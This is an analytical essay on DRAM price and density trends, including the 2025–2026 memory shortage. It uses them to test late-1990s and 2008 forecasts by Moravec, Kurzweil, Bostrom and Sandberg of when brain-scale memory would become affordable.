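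Capacitance is the area of a capacitor's plates multiplied by the permittivity of the insulator between them (how well the material supports stored charge) and divided by the insulator's thickness. Chipmakers increased the area by building upwards, so the capacitor is now a narrow column dozens of times taller than it is wide. Such tall columns are hard to etch evenly and can lean against their neighbours. Chipmakers also thinned the insulator to a few nanometres, where electrons begin to tunnel through it. They have also used materials with a higher permittivity, but these generally leak more.

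The effect on density shows in the capacity of a single chip. In the 1970s and 1980s, capacity quadrupled about every three years. The most recent quadrupling, from 8 to 32 gigabits, took roughly a decade, from around 2014 to 2023. The chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimated in *The Memory Wall* (2024) that bits per area grew about a hundredfold per decade in DRAM's best years and only twofold in the latest decade.

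Manufacturers give better figures. Micron claimed 35% more bits per area for the generation it introduced in late 2022, and another 30% for the one it introduced in early 2025. By these figures, density rose by a factor of about 1.75 in the four years after the previous generation came out in early 2021, or 15% a year. If a finished wafer cost the same in every generation, the cost per bit would fall by 13% a year, close to the rate at which prices fell after 2010. But wafers have become more expensive to process, so the true saving per bit is presumably smaller. The newest generations use extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which cost well over $100 million each.

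### Three manufacturers

The slowdown also coincided with consolidation in the industry. About twenty companies made DRAM in the mid-1990s. The German maker Qimonda became insolvent in 2009, and Micron bought Elpida, a bankrupt Japanese rival, in 2013. That left Samsung, SK hynix and Micron with nearly the whole market. They took 91.5% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2025, according to Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ*.

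Because there are only three large makers, each knows that building a new factory will lower the price of its own output as well as its rivals', so they can all limit construction without any agreement. Several makers have pleaded guilty to fixing DRAM prices between 1999 and 2002, when the industry had more makers than it does now.

But restraint by the makers can't explain most of the slowdown. If costs had kept falling at the old rate while prices did not, the three companies should have earned ever larger profits. They did very well in 2017 and 2018, but in 2023, with spot prices around $2 per gigabyte, Micron lost almost $6 billion and SK hynix also lost heavily. The old trend implied a price of roughly 20 cents by 2019. Companies that lost money at $2 could not have sold at 20 cents for long, however strong the competition.

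Concentration probably matters more in a shortage, because supply then depends on how fast three companies choose to build. The three held 87.6% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, by the figures in The Korea Times' *Samsung extends lead in global DRAM market with 39% share* (2026). The smaller makers have gained from the shortage. Nanya of Taiwan, which sells older kinds of DRAM that the leaders are abandoning, raised its quarterly revenue from $0.63 billion to almost $4.2 billion in a year.

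### Vertical transistors and stacked cells

Engineers express the area of a memory cell in F², where F is half the spacing of the finest repeating lines on the chip. Current DRAM cells take up 6F². If the transistor stands upright with the capacitor directly above it, the cell can shrink to 4F², and the same area holds 50% more bits. This one-time gain would equal about three years of progress at 15% a year.

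Stacked DRAM, usually called 3D DRAM, places many layers of cells on one chip, with the capacitors lying on their sides. Flash makers took a similar step in the 2010s. In 3D DRAM, a single patterning step could shape cells in every layer at once. HBM stacks finished chips, which does not make the bits cheaper because each chip has already gone through the full manufacturing process. A capacitor on its side takes up far more of the chip's area than an upright one, so a 3D DRAM chip needs many layers to fit more cells into the same area than a flat chip. The silicon in those layers must also be good enough for transistors that barely leak.

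The dates for both designs are uncertain. Samsung's roadmap of March 2024 put a first version of the vertical transistor in 2025 and stacked DRAM around 2030. In 2025 the Korean press expected products with vertical transistors in two or three years. SK hynix announced in June 2025 that it would use vertical transistors and then stacked DRAM for its generations below 10 nanometres. Neither design is in the outlook for the next year. 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：第2季DRAM產業營收季增59.5% 供給擴張仍不及需求成長* reports that the three makers will increase the number of bits they produce in 2026 and 2027 mainly by moving faster to their most advanced existing processes. They can add a few more wafers by streamlining production, buying clean rooms (the dust-free halls where chips are made) and taking space from other products.

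### The price rise of 2025 and 2026

The shortage began in the second half of 2025, when the large cloud companies were setting their 2026 budgets. *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?* (Burch, 2026) reports that DRAM stocks fell from 9.5 weeks of supply in July to three weeks in early December.

TrendForce forecasts how much contract prices will change each quarter and sometimes later publishes the final change. The table gives both for conventional DRAM, which excludes HBM, and the revenue of the whole industry, including HBM. TrendForce raised its forecast for the last quarter of 2025 once, and the final change still far exceeded the raised forecast. The forecasts for the first quarter of 2026 come from TrendForce's *Memory Makers Prioritize Server Applications, Driving Across-the-Board Price Increases in 1Q26* (2026) and Evertiq's *DRAMpocalypse* (2026), and the final change comes from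 Evertiq's *DRAM prices surge* (2026).

| Quarter | First forecast | Revised forecast | Final price change | Industry revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | – | – | – | $41.4 billion |
| Q4 2025 | 8–13% | 18–23% | 45–50% | $53.6 billion |
| Q1 2026 | 55–60% | 90–95% | 93–98% | $97.0 billion |
| Q2 2026 | 58–63% | – | – | $154.7 billion |
| Q3 2026 | 13–18% | – | – | $192.6 billion |
| Q4 2026 | 10–15% | – | – | – |

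News reports of TrendForce's revenue figures confirm that contract prices rose in the second and third quarters of 2026 but give no percentage. The final changes alone multiplied prices by 2.8 to 3.0 in six months.

Quarterly revenue rose to 4.7 times its level a year earlier, mostly because of higher prices, since shipments grew little. Revenue initially rose more slowly than contract prices. In the last quarter of 2025 it grew by 29.4%, while conventional contract prices rose by 45–50%. Evertiq reports that Samsung's average selling price rose by about 40% and Micron's by only 17%, because Micron had negotiated its contracts earlier. Changes in quarterly contract prices therefore take time to affect everything a company sells.

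USC's *DRAM Deficit* attributes the shortage to the makers' decision to cut ordinary DRAM in favour of HBM. That was clearly part of the cause, since the two compete for the same production lines and HBM3e still sold for more than four times the price of DDR5 in the second quarter of 2025. But Evertiq notes that in early 2026 HBM contract prices were falling while those of ordinary DRAM almost doubled. The extra demand had spread to ordinary DRAM as cloud companies moved from training language models to running them for customers and bought general-purpose servers, which use standard modules, as well as AI servers.

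The makers served these buyers first and sold what was left to PC and phone companies. Samsung switched some flash production to DRAM, and Micron announced in December 2025 that it would close Crucial, its consumer brand. TrendForce expected PC DRAM prices to more than double in the first quarter of 2026, which would be the largest quarterly rise on record.

Burch also suggests that the shortage may be partly deliberate. According to reports in October 2025, OpenAI planned to buy 900,000 wafers a month from Samsung and SK hynix, up to 40% of world DRAM output. Burch estimates that OpenAI needs less than 30% of that and says that the company may want to stop people from running models on their own devices. The evidence for this is thin. A South Korean presidential adviser linked the 900,000 wafers to 2029, and supplying that many would require new factories, since the figure is about 70% of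 what the two makers could produce together in February 2026. Burch's estimate of OpenAI's needs also covers only one group of data centres, and its inputs, three million circuit boards at half a wafer each, give 1.5 million wafers, not the three million in the article.

Reports disagree about the rise in DRAM prices in the last quarter of 2026. TrendForce forecast a rise of 10–15% for conventional DRAM, according to 聯合新聞網's *集邦：AI Server增量需求支撐第4季記憶體合約價漲勢 DRAM季增10-15%*. On 21 October the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported about 20%, a figure TrendForce had apparently taken from other reports. HBM may account for some of the difference, because TrendForce's own forecast with HBM included is 15–20%.

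The same item gives price rises of about 80% for the second quarter and 40% for the third, well above TrendForce's forecasts of 58–63% and 13–18%. Industry revenue rose by only 24.5% in the third quarter, so 40% looks high, but it is still possible because revenue lagged far behind contract prices in late 2025. The 10–15% range is better supported for the fourth quarter because TrendForce repeated it at an event in Seoul on 18 November, according to EconoTimes.

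The compounded price increase depends on the source. With TrendForce's forecasts for the three quarters that lack final figures, conventional contract prices at the end of 2026 would be 5.5 to 6.6 times their level in the third quarter of 2025. With IT之家's figures, they would be 8.5 to 9 times that level.

### Prices per gigabyte

The prices below come from several kinds of sale. The spot prices are from ksec. Three of the retail prices are from another personal blog, Battlepenguin's *When was the last time RAM was this expensive?* (2026), and are what one buyer paid or saw in shops. The latest retail average is from Pritchard's *RAM Prices in 2027* (2026), and the contract price and the average for all DRAM are from TechRadar. The last column shows what the 100-terabyte target would cost at each price.

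| Date | Price per gigabyte | Kind of price | Cost of 100 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | $2.60 | Spot | $260,000 |
| December 2022 | under $2 | Spot | under $200,000 |
| July 2024 | $3.28 | Retail, one 64 GB DDR5 kit | $328,000 |
| September 2025 | $2.69 | Retail, one 32 GB DDR5 kit | $269,000 |
| March 2026 | $11.56 | Retail, the same kit | $1.16 million |
| Q3 2026 | about $15 | Average across all DRAM | $1.5 million |
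| September 2026 | $24 | Contract, 16-gigabit DDR5 chip | $2.4 million |
| November 2026 | about $21 | Retail average, 32 GB DDR5 kits | $2.1 million |

Only large differences between the rows are meaningful. Stanford's prices should be lower than these averages because it records only the cheapest module each month. In September 2026 a bare chip cost more under contract than a finished module cost in shops two months later, presumably because shops were still selling modules made from chips bought earlier. The average price for all DRAM was lower than either, partly because long-term agreements limited what some of the biggest buyers paid.

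Between September 2025 and November 2026 the retail price rose by a factor of almost eight. That increase is equal to about twelve and a half years of price declines at the rate since 2010, or four and a half years at the old rate. In August 2026, TechSpot reported a comparison by the computer scientist Daniel Lemire that put prices at their 2007 level. If his charts use nominal dollars, memory was still cheaper in real terms than in 2007, because American consumer prices have risen by more than half since then.

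### A shortage or a lasting change

Demand may have outrun supply only temporarily, in which case prices will eventually return to their slow downward trend. Prices have fallen back before. The 8-gigabit chip that cost $8.20 in September 2018 lost two-thirds of its price in little more than a year.

Some signs already point in that direction. In November 2026 TrendForce forecast that prices would rise 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3–8% in the second, and 0–5% in each of the last two. 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026) reports that a week later TrendForce thought prices might be flat in the second half. Pritchard adds that TrendForce expects them to fall in 2028. Customers are also reaching the limit of what they can pay, and smartphone production is shrinking. A planned expansion of Chinese factories could add supply, and EconoTimes reports that most of the new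 capacity should be available within two years.

Prices would still be very high under these forecasts. The quarterly changes forecast for 2027 compound to a rise of 8% to 31% between the end of 2026 and the end of 2027. TrendForce expects DRAM revenue to grow by 69% in 2027, to $1.15 trillion. Its quarterly forecasts for 2026 and 2027 imply that the average price would be about 45% higher in 2027 than in 2026, mostly because of increases before 2027. The number of bits sold would therefore grow by only about 16%, which implies little new supply.

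The other reading is that demand from AI has raised the price of memory permanently, or at least for many years. The chief executive of SK hynix expects 2027 to be the industry's worst year for shortages and demand to exceed supply beyond 2030. His company profits if buyers believe this, and earlier in 2026 it spoke of a shortage until 2028. Han (2026), in *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027*, expects the imbalance to worsen as makers sign more long-term agreements. These agreements leave less memory for other customers, but they don't increase demand, and their price caps limit what the customers who signed them pay.

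The most striking forecast on this side is in TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026). In August, TrendForce expected memory to take 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while their total spending grew by 98% and then 50%. This implies that their spending on everything else, including processors and buildings, would fall by about 9% in 2027. It is hard to see why they would buy so much memory with fewer new machines to put it in. In November, TrendForce lowered its forecast of 2027 memory revenue, but still expected DRAM revenue to grow by 69%.

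The makers' costs support the first reading. Nothing in the technology made a gigabyte several times more expensive to produce between 2025 and 2026. Burch quotes a consultant who called the extra income "literally free money", since the companies had built no new factories to earn it. The price increase is almost entirely profit, and profits this large normally attract new capacity. But clean rooms take years to build, and the three companies are cautious because of what happened in 2023.

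The next low in the price will be the clearest test of whether the surge is one more cycle. If the rate of decline since 2010 still holds, the price will fall from $2.69 in September 2025 to about $1.20 in 2030, in constant dollars. A low near that level would mean the surge was part of the usual cycle, though an extreme one. If prices instead settle at $5 or more while makers earn high profits, demand or weak competition would be keeping memory expensive, and new factories could still bring the price down. If profits are ordinary at that price, the cost of making a bit would have stopped falling, and cheaper DRAM would have to wait for stacked cells or a similar technology.

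## Moravec and Kurzweil on a brain-sized memory for $1,000

A $1,000 machine with 100 terabytes of memory needs memory that costs at most one cent per gigabyte. DRAM has never come close to that price. Even at the low point of 2023, its contract price was about $1.30 per gigabyte. In the late 1990s, Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who writes popular books about the future of technology, expected memory to become this cheap in the 2020s. Kurzweil extrapolated the price of memory directly, while Moravec extrapolated the price of processing and assumed that the price of memory would fall as fast.

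### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, began with processing speed, which he measured in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. He wanted a piece of the brain whose work engineers already knew how to reproduce, and he chose the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million nerve fibres leave it, each signalling an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and it seems to process about ten images a second. Robot vision programs took about 100 instructions to make one such detection, so the retina's work comes to

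1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

The brain has a volume of 1,500 cubic centimetres, which Moravec took to be about 100,000 times that of the retina. Multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by 100,000 gives 100 million MIPS for the whole brain. The scaling factor is rough. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. A retina a full centimetre square would have a volume of 0.05 cubic centimetres, and the brain would be only 30,000 times as large.

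Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second on special chips. A general-purpose computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's chess play was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with one-thirtieth efficiency. He gave no independent reason for that fraction, so the comparison only weakly supports the estimate.

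The memory estimate is based on synapses rather than the retina. It assumes the usual count of 100 trillion synapses at one byte each, for a total of 100 million megabytes.

### One megabyte per MIPS

Moravec thus estimated the brain at 100 million MIPS and 100 million megabytes. He pointed out that computers had always had the same ratio of speed to memory. The first electronic computers had a few thousand bytes of memory and did a few thousand calculations per second. Medium-sized machines of 1980 had a million of each, supercomputers of 1990 a billion, and the largest supercomputers of the late 1990s a trillion.

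Dividing a computer's memory by its speed gives roughly the time it takes to run once through its memory. At one megabyte per MIPS, this is one second. Moravec illustrated the ratio with Apple's early Macintosh computers, which all ran at about half a MIPS. The original 1984 model had an eighth of a megabyte, which it could run through in a quarter of a second. People considered it very fast, but it could run only small programs. A version with half a megabyte ran larger programs at a tolerable speed. The one-megabyte version was nearly too slow, and the four-megabyte version, which took eight seconds to run through its memory, was intolerably slow. Moravec argued that customers maintained the ratio by asking whether their next dollar would be better spent on speed or memory.

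Moravec based his date on processing speed alone. He plotted the MIPS that $1,000 would buy for 150 machines built since 1900. The doubling time had shortened from two years after the war to 18 months in the 1980s and about 12 months in the late 1990s. According to Moravec's *Power and Presence* (1998), personal computers reached a little over 100 MIPS in 1997. They needed to become a million times faster, which takes 20 doublings. That puts the date at 2017 if speed doubles every year and 2027 if it doubles every 18 months. Moravec gave the date as the 2020s and, in another passage, "before 2030". He did not extrapolate the price of memory in the paper. A $1,000 machine that fast would have 100 terabytes of memory only if it also came with a megabyte for every MIPS.

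The predicted processing power arrived more or less on time. Grace (2015), in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, converted 100 million MIPS into about 3 × 10^13 floating-point operations per second, the unit manufacturers now use to rate processors. In 2020 Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 3080, a $699 graphics card for gamers with a peak speed of about 3 × 10^13 operations per second. Few programs reach that peak, and a graphics card is much less flexible than the general-purpose computer Moravec had in mind. But the card had only 10 gigabytes of memory, and at one megabyte per MIPS it would have needed 100,000 gigabytes.

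Moravec had allowed for such exceptions. He noted that audio and video processors had many MIPS for each megabyte, while time-lapse security cameras had many megabytes for each MIPS. He still expected machines that interact with people to stay near the one-second ratio. Ordinary home computers stayed fairly near it for a while. In 2009 he estimated their speed at about 10,000 MIPS, and they typically had 2 to 4 gigabytes of memory, a ratio of 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. But the hardware that now runs large neural networks descends from graphics cards.

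By 2009 Moravec had become less optimistic about processing too. Grace quotes him as writing that cost reductions had "abated" since 1990 and that closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years, which moved his date to between 2029 and 2039. Grace knew of no evidence for such a slowdown and found that 2015 prices were in line with his original curve.

### The commentary and Moravec's replies

The journal published readers' comments alongside the paper. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, doubted that hardware set the pace of AI. He argued that Moravec's examples of progress, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that many researchers had avoided because they seemed to need fast processors. Those researchers preferred problems that seemed to be limited by how much a program knew. Moravec answered that most human intuition is unconscious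 and requires "Teraops as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". Hanson then asked whether faster computers would speed up the gathering of that knowledge.

The question was a good one because an empty memory of 100 terabytes is of little use. Moravec admitted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous computers, but argued that processing power was the limit at the time. In his simple model, computing costs halve every year, and a thousand researchers who start with 100 MIPS each reach human-level AI in year 20. Ten researchers sharing the same budget would have fast enough machines by year 14, though Moravec doubted that so few people could make all the necessary discoveries. The model does not include memory or data.

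Sandberg, writing ten years before the brain emulation roadmap, considered the retina a poor sample because it is flat, highly optimised and repetitive, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. He also preferred to scale by neurons, of which the retina has 10^8 and the brain 10^11 to 10^12, a ratio of 1,000 to 10,000. From this he concluded that Moravec's 100 million MIPS might be one or two orders of magnitude too small, but his ratio gives a lower figure, 1 to 10 million MIPS.

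Sandberg's second estimate was higher. He divided the cortex into about 10^8 columns of 100 neurons and assumed that each column connects to 1% of the others, which makes 10^14 links. At 100 signals a second on each link and one instruction per signal, the brain needs 10^16 instructions per second, or 10 billion MIPS. He accepted one byte per synapse, which he said seemed consistent with modelling experience. On these figures a brain has a hundred MIPS for every megabyte, which does not fit the match Moravec found between the two.

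Moravec replied that volume was a better guide than the number of neurons, since evolution can make one large neuron as easily as two small ones. He granted that the retina might compute more per unit of volume than other tissue because vision is so important, or less because the retina has to be thin and transparent. He did not think counting signals was a useful way to measure computation.

Another reader, Paul Hughes, suggested that microtubules, protein tubes inside each neuron, might also process information. If so, he wrote, Moravec would have to increase both his speed and his memory figures at least a hundredfold. Moravec replied that he had based his estimate on what the whole retina accomplishes, so it already covered every mechanism inside the retina. That is a fair defence of the 100 million MIPS, but not of the 100 million megabytes, which he had calculated from individual synapses.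 Wlodzislaw Duch made an argument in the same discussion that does support the memory estimate. He saw no evidence that microtubules compute anything, and noted that they occur in all cells with a nucleus, including those of single-celled animals.

Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect, questioned the assumption that the cheap machine had to be a general-purpose computer. Moravec agreed that specialised hardware is sometimes worthwhile and mentioned the graphics chips then appearing in personal computers, but he suspected the advantage might not last. Clemmensen was right. Graphics chips kept their lead in arithmetic, which is a large part of why speed and memory diverged so much.

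Moravec chose a budget of $1,000 because a machine with human abilities makes economic sense only if it costs less than a human. David Villa asked why nobody would spend $20 million to prove the idea or to build something smarter than people. Moravec thought it would cost at least hundreds of millions, and that no one with that much money saw a need for it. Grace later objected that $1,000 is far too low a threshold. A machine at that price, working 40 hours a week for a few years, would cost about 16 cents an hour. One that replaced a worker earning $50 an hour for three years should be worth about $1 million.

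Whether the memory forecast failed depends on the budget. At $1 million, the 100-terabyte target requires DRAM at $10 per gigabyte. The contract price was $8.20 in September 2018, even at the top of a price cycle. By Grace's standard, the memory for a brain-sized network became affordable well before the middle of the 2020s and stayed affordable until prices rose in 2026.

### Would speed run short before memory?

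Other forecasters of the time gave memory even less attention. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, argued that anyone who could build a fast enough processor would have little trouble providing enough memory. He assumed 10^11 neurons with 5,000 synapses each, about 100 signals per second at every synapse and 5 bits per signal, for a total of roughly 10^17 operations per second. Like Moravec, he believed that computers have about one byte of memory for each operation per second. A machine that fast would then have 10^17 bytes, about 200 times the 5 × 10^14 bytes (500 terabytes) needed to store one byte per synapse.

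The conclusion depends on simulating every neuron. Bostrom noted that Moravec's method, which imitates the combined effect of about a thousand neurons at a time, needs only 10^14 operations per second. Memory would then be the larger requirement. But he argued that anyone able to simplify the processing a thousandfold could probably reduce the memory at least tenfold, so memory was "almost certainly" not much harder to provide than speed.

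Bostrom was right about supercomputers. China's Sunway TaihuLight reached about 10^17 operations per second in 2016, within the range of 2015 to 2024 that he had given for his upper estimate. It had 1.3 petabytes of memory, more than twice what his estimate for the brain's synapses requires. TaihuLight had only about a seventieth of a byte for each operation per second, so the one-byte ratio had already failed by then, but Bostrom's margin of 200 was large enough to cover the shortfall.

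Whether processing or memory costs more depends on the estimate of the brain's processing speed. At 10^17 operations per second, processing would require about 3,400 of the graphics cards described above, at a list price of $2.3 million. Five hundred terabytes of DRAM would cost $1.3 million at the September 2025 price of $2.69 per gigabyte, so processing is the larger expense, as Bostrom said. At Moravec's 10^14 operations per second, four cards are enough and cost less than $3,000, while memory costs about $135,000 even if it also shrinks tenfold, to 50 terabytes. The more a designer can simplify the processing, the larger memory's share of the total cost, and a $1,000 machine would require a great deal of simplification.

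### Kurzweil's forecasts for 2023 and 2018

In his 1999 book, Kurzweil estimated the brain's memory at 100 trillion synapse strengths, or "about a million billion bits". That is 10^15 bits (125 terabytes), or 10 bits per synapse. (Sandberg and Bostrom's collection of estimates lists 10^12 bits for this book, a thousand times less than the book's own figure.) A billion bits of memory cost about $200 in 1998, and Kurzweil wrote that the capacity of memory circuits doubled every 18 months. He concluded that a million billion bits would cost about $1,000 by 2023.

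The arithmetic is nearly right. At the 1998 price, 10^15 bits cost $200 million, so the price had to fall by a factor of 200,000 to reach $1,000. That takes 17.6 halvings, or a little over 26 years at 18 months each, which leads to 2024. Halving every 18 months is equivalent to falling tenfold every five years, very close to the rate at which DRAM prices had been falling for decades.

Kurzweil added that the date could come sooner because electronic memory is much faster than the brain, and there are ways to use speed to make up for having less memory. But these methods mostly save space by recalculating results instead of storing them. A network's learned weights come from long training, so a computer can't quickly recalculate them whenever it needs them.

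In his 2005 book, Kurzweil instead estimated human memory by counting "chunks", meaning familiar patterns or facts. Experts in many fields, such as chess masters, seem to know about 100,000 chunks. Kurzweil guessed that this professional knowledge was as little as 1% of everything a person knows, which gives 10^7 chunks. He allowed a million bits for each, based on his experience designing pattern-recognition and expert systems, and arrived at 10^13 bits, or 1.25 terabytes. A semiconductor industry roadmap implied that this much memory would cost $1,000 by around 2018.

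In the same passage, Kurzweil made a second estimate based on connections. He now allowed 10,000 bits per connection, a thousand times more than in 1999, for a total of 10^18 bits. He concluded that hardware able to emulate a human brain's functions would cost about $1,000 by around 2020. That date fits the smaller memory estimate but not the larger. If 10^13 bits cost $1,000 in 2018 and prices fall tenfold every five years, 10^18 bits would cost $1,000 in about 2043.

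The table compares the two dated forecasts, and Moravec's, with DRAM prices in or near the target year.

| Forecast | Memory for $1,000 | Price required per gigabyte | Actual price per gigabyte | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil (2005), for about 2018 | 1.25 TB | $0.80 | $8.20 (contract, September 2018) | about $10,000 |
| Kurzweil (1999), for 2023 | 125 TB | $0.008 | $1.30 (contract, late summer 2023) | about $160,000 |
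| Moravec (1998), for the 2020s | 100 TB | $0.01 | $2.69 (retail, September 2025) | $269,000 |

The forecast was for 2018, a year of high memory prices. Agentic Sciences' *Memory Price Index* (2026), a partly reconstructed series, also puts mainstream DRAM at about $8 per gigabyte at the 2017–2018 peak. But the forecast did not come true in cheaper years either. The lowest price per gigabyte among the retail kits that Agentic Sciences lists is $1.33, for 64 gigabytes of older DDR4 memory that once sold for $85. At that price, 1.25 terabytes would cost about $1,660, which is still more than $1,000.

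Kurzweil's forecast for 2023 missed by a factor of about 160, even though memory prices that year were among the lowest on record. The price per gigabyte fell from $1,600 in 1998 to $1.30 in 2023, a drop of about 1,200-fold, while his forecast required a 200,000-fold drop. Prices fell tenfold every eight years instead of every five.

### The years remaining

The time left until 100 terabytes of DRAM cost $1,000 depends on the current price and on the decade time, D. Stanford's series of lowest retail prices gives $11.41 per gigabyte for 2026. TrendForce (2026) listed average prices of roughly $14 per gigabyte for several laptop modules that spring, so $11.41 is reasonable for a lowest price. The calculation then runs:

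- cost of the target: 100,000 GB × $11.41 = $1,141,000
- required fall: $1,141,000 ÷ $1,000 = 1,141
- number of tenfold falls: log₁₀(1,141) = 3.06
- years remaining: 3.06 × 4.8 = 14.7, or 3.06 × 14 = 42.8

Prices would reach the target in about 2041 at the old rate of decline, or in about 2069 at the rate AI Impacts found for the years since 2010.

The wait is shorter if calculated from the price before the recent rise. Battlepenguin paid $2.69 per gigabyte in September 2025. S&P Global (2026) reported that Samsung earned $0.36 per unit of conventional DRAM in 2025, which is $2.88 per gigabyte if the unit is a gigabit, as it probably is. The last column below uses the slower decline that AI Impacts found in its second set of prices.

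| Starting price per gigabyte | Cost of 100 TB | Years left if D = 4.8 | Years left if D = 14 | Years left if D = 18.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.69 (September 2025) | $269,000 | 12 | 34 | 45 |
| $11.41 (2026) | $1.14 million | 15 | 43 | 57 |
| $21 (retail average, November 2026) | $2.1 million | 16 | 47 | 61 |

If the 2026 price rise is temporary, the first row is the best guide, because applying the long-run rate of decline to a peak price carries the temporary increase into every later year. Every row assumes that the whole $1,000 goes to memory. Setting aside half for the processor and everything else adds about a year and a half at the old rate of decline, or about four years at the rate since 2010.

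### Where the forecasts went wrong

An error in the synapse estimate can't explain a miss this large. In September 2025, $1,000 bought about 370 gigabytes of DRAM. That is 0.03 bits for each of 100 trillion synapses, whereas the lowest estimate from synapse sizes in rat tissue is 2 bits. At 2 bits per synapse, the brain would need only 25 terabytes, but that much DRAM still cost $67,000. Hard disks of the same capacity would have been far cheaper, but much too slow to run the network at a useful speed.

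Kurzweil's 1998 price of $1,600 per gigabyte had to fall by a factor of 160,000 to reach one cent, the price at which Moravec's 100 terabytes would cost $1,000. At the old rate, about 5.1 years per tenfold fall in nominal dollars, that would have taken a little over 26 years, until about 2025, in the middle of Moravec's decade. Moravec never did this calculation, but the starting price doesn't explain the miss either. The recent price surge made the miss four to eight times worse, but 100 terabytes already cost 269 times the $1,000 target before most of the surge.

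Moravec and Kurzweil were wrong about how fast memory would become cheaper, as the decline in DRAM prices slowed in about 2010. Kurzweil assumed the rate openly, while Moravec assumed it through his ratio, which could hold only if memory became cheaper as fast as processing did. Both had reasons to trust the trend. Moravec recalled that engineers in the mid-1970s had confidently predicted the end of chip progress and been wrong, and he dismissed similar warnings from 1996 that it might end within a decade. Bostrom was more careful, writing that Moore's law probably had little predictive power beyond the next fifteen years and that forecasts for the period after 2012 would have to rest on what was physically feasible.

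## The 2008 brain emulation roadmap and its 2019 date

Moravec forecast the price of processing and assumed that memory would keep up. In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom dated memory and processing separately and allowed a budget of $1 million instead of $1,000. They expected that by 2019 this budget would buy 8,000 terabytes of working memory, enough to hold every neuron and synapse of a human brain. That much DRAM cost more than $20 million in 2019, and by late 2026 it cost well over $100 million at most prices.

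### Storage at each level of detail

An emulation must reproduce whatever details of a brain affect its behaviour, and nobody knew how fine those details were. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore considered several levels of detail, from whole brain regions down to single molecules. For each level, they counted the items a computer would have to store, multiplied by the bytes per item, and estimated the earliest year in which $1 million would buy that much memory. The table below shows four of these levels. The price in the fourth column is the $1 million budget divided by the memory required.

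| Level | Items to store | Memory | Price needed per gigabyte | Earliest year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron populations | 10^13 connections at 5 bytes | 50 TB | $20 | already affordable |
| Spiking neural network | 10^15 connections at 8 bytes | 8,000 TB | 12.5 cents | 2019 |
| Electrophysiology | 10^16 state variables at 1 byte | 10,000 TB | 10 cents | 2019 |
| Metabolome | 10^18 concentrations at 1 byte | 10^6 TB | 0.1 cents | 2029 |

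The coarsest of these models treats the brain as 100 million populations of about a thousand neurons each. For each connection between populations, it uses three bytes to record where the connection leads, one for its strength and one for another changing quantity. The spiking network model stores each connection between individual neurons separately, using four bytes for the wiring and four for the connection's state. The electrophysiology model divides each neuron into small compartments and tracks their electrical state. The metabolome model tracks the concentrations of 100 small molecules in each of 10^16 compartments.

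The wiring allowances are slightly too small, because four bytes can distinguish only about 4.3 billion destinations and the model has 100 billion neurons. A fifth byte would raise the total to 9,000 terabytes, but at the roadmap's rate of progress this would delay the date by only three months.

The spiking network needs 80 times as much memory as the 100-terabyte target because it has ten times as many synapses and uses eight bytes for each instead of one.

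### The arithmetic behind 2019

In an appendix, Sandberg and Bostrom fitted a trend to McCallum's memory prices, converted to 2007 dollars. They found that memory per dollar grew "neatly exponentially", tenfold every 4.8 years. The year in which the price reaches a required level is then

year = 2007 + 4.8 × log₁₀(price in 2007 ÷ price required)

The roadmap does not give its 2007 memory price, but it can be calculated from the 2019 date. The formula has the price falling tenfold every 4.8 years, so over 12 years it should fall by a factor of 10^2.5, or about 316. The 2019 price of 12.5 cents per gigabyte therefore implies a 2007 price of about $40. At that price, the 50 terabytes for the population model cost $2 million in 2007, and the cost would have halved by the middle of 2008. This fits the roadmap's assessment that the population model was already affordable when the roadmap came out.

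A larger budget brings every date forward. A project with $1 billion can pay 1,000 times as much per gigabyte as one with $1 million, so it doesn't have to wait for the last three tenfold falls in price. Each fall takes 4.8 years, so Sandberg and Bostrom subtracted 14.4 years for what they called a "Manhattan project".

For the spiking network, subtracting 14.4 years gives a date of about 2004 or 2005, and this version of the forecast was accurate. Battlepenguin paid $76 per gigabyte for a small module in May 2005, and at that price 8,000 terabytes cost about $600 million. For the metabolome, the date becomes 2014 or 2015, and the forecast required memory to cost $1 per gigabyte by then. It cost about $10 in 2014, so a billion dollars bought only a tenth of the memory needed.

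### The starting price and the slope

DigiPen, an American college for game developers, publishes a list of retail prices on its website, *Cost Comparisons*, that can be used to follow the forecast from year to year. The table compares these prices, not adjusted for inflation, with a line that starts at $40 in 2007 and falls tenfold every 4.8 years.

| Date | Roadmap's trend line | Recorded price per gigabyte | Recorded price ÷ trend |
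|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | $40 | $70 | 1.8 |
| April 2008 | $25 | $20 | 0.8 |
| April 2010 | $9.50 | $30 | 3.2 |
| April 2012 | $3.60 | $7 | 1.9 |
| April 2014 | $1.40 | $10 | 7 |
| May 2016 | $0.53 | $4 | 8 |
| May 2019 | $0.13 | $5.30 | 42 |

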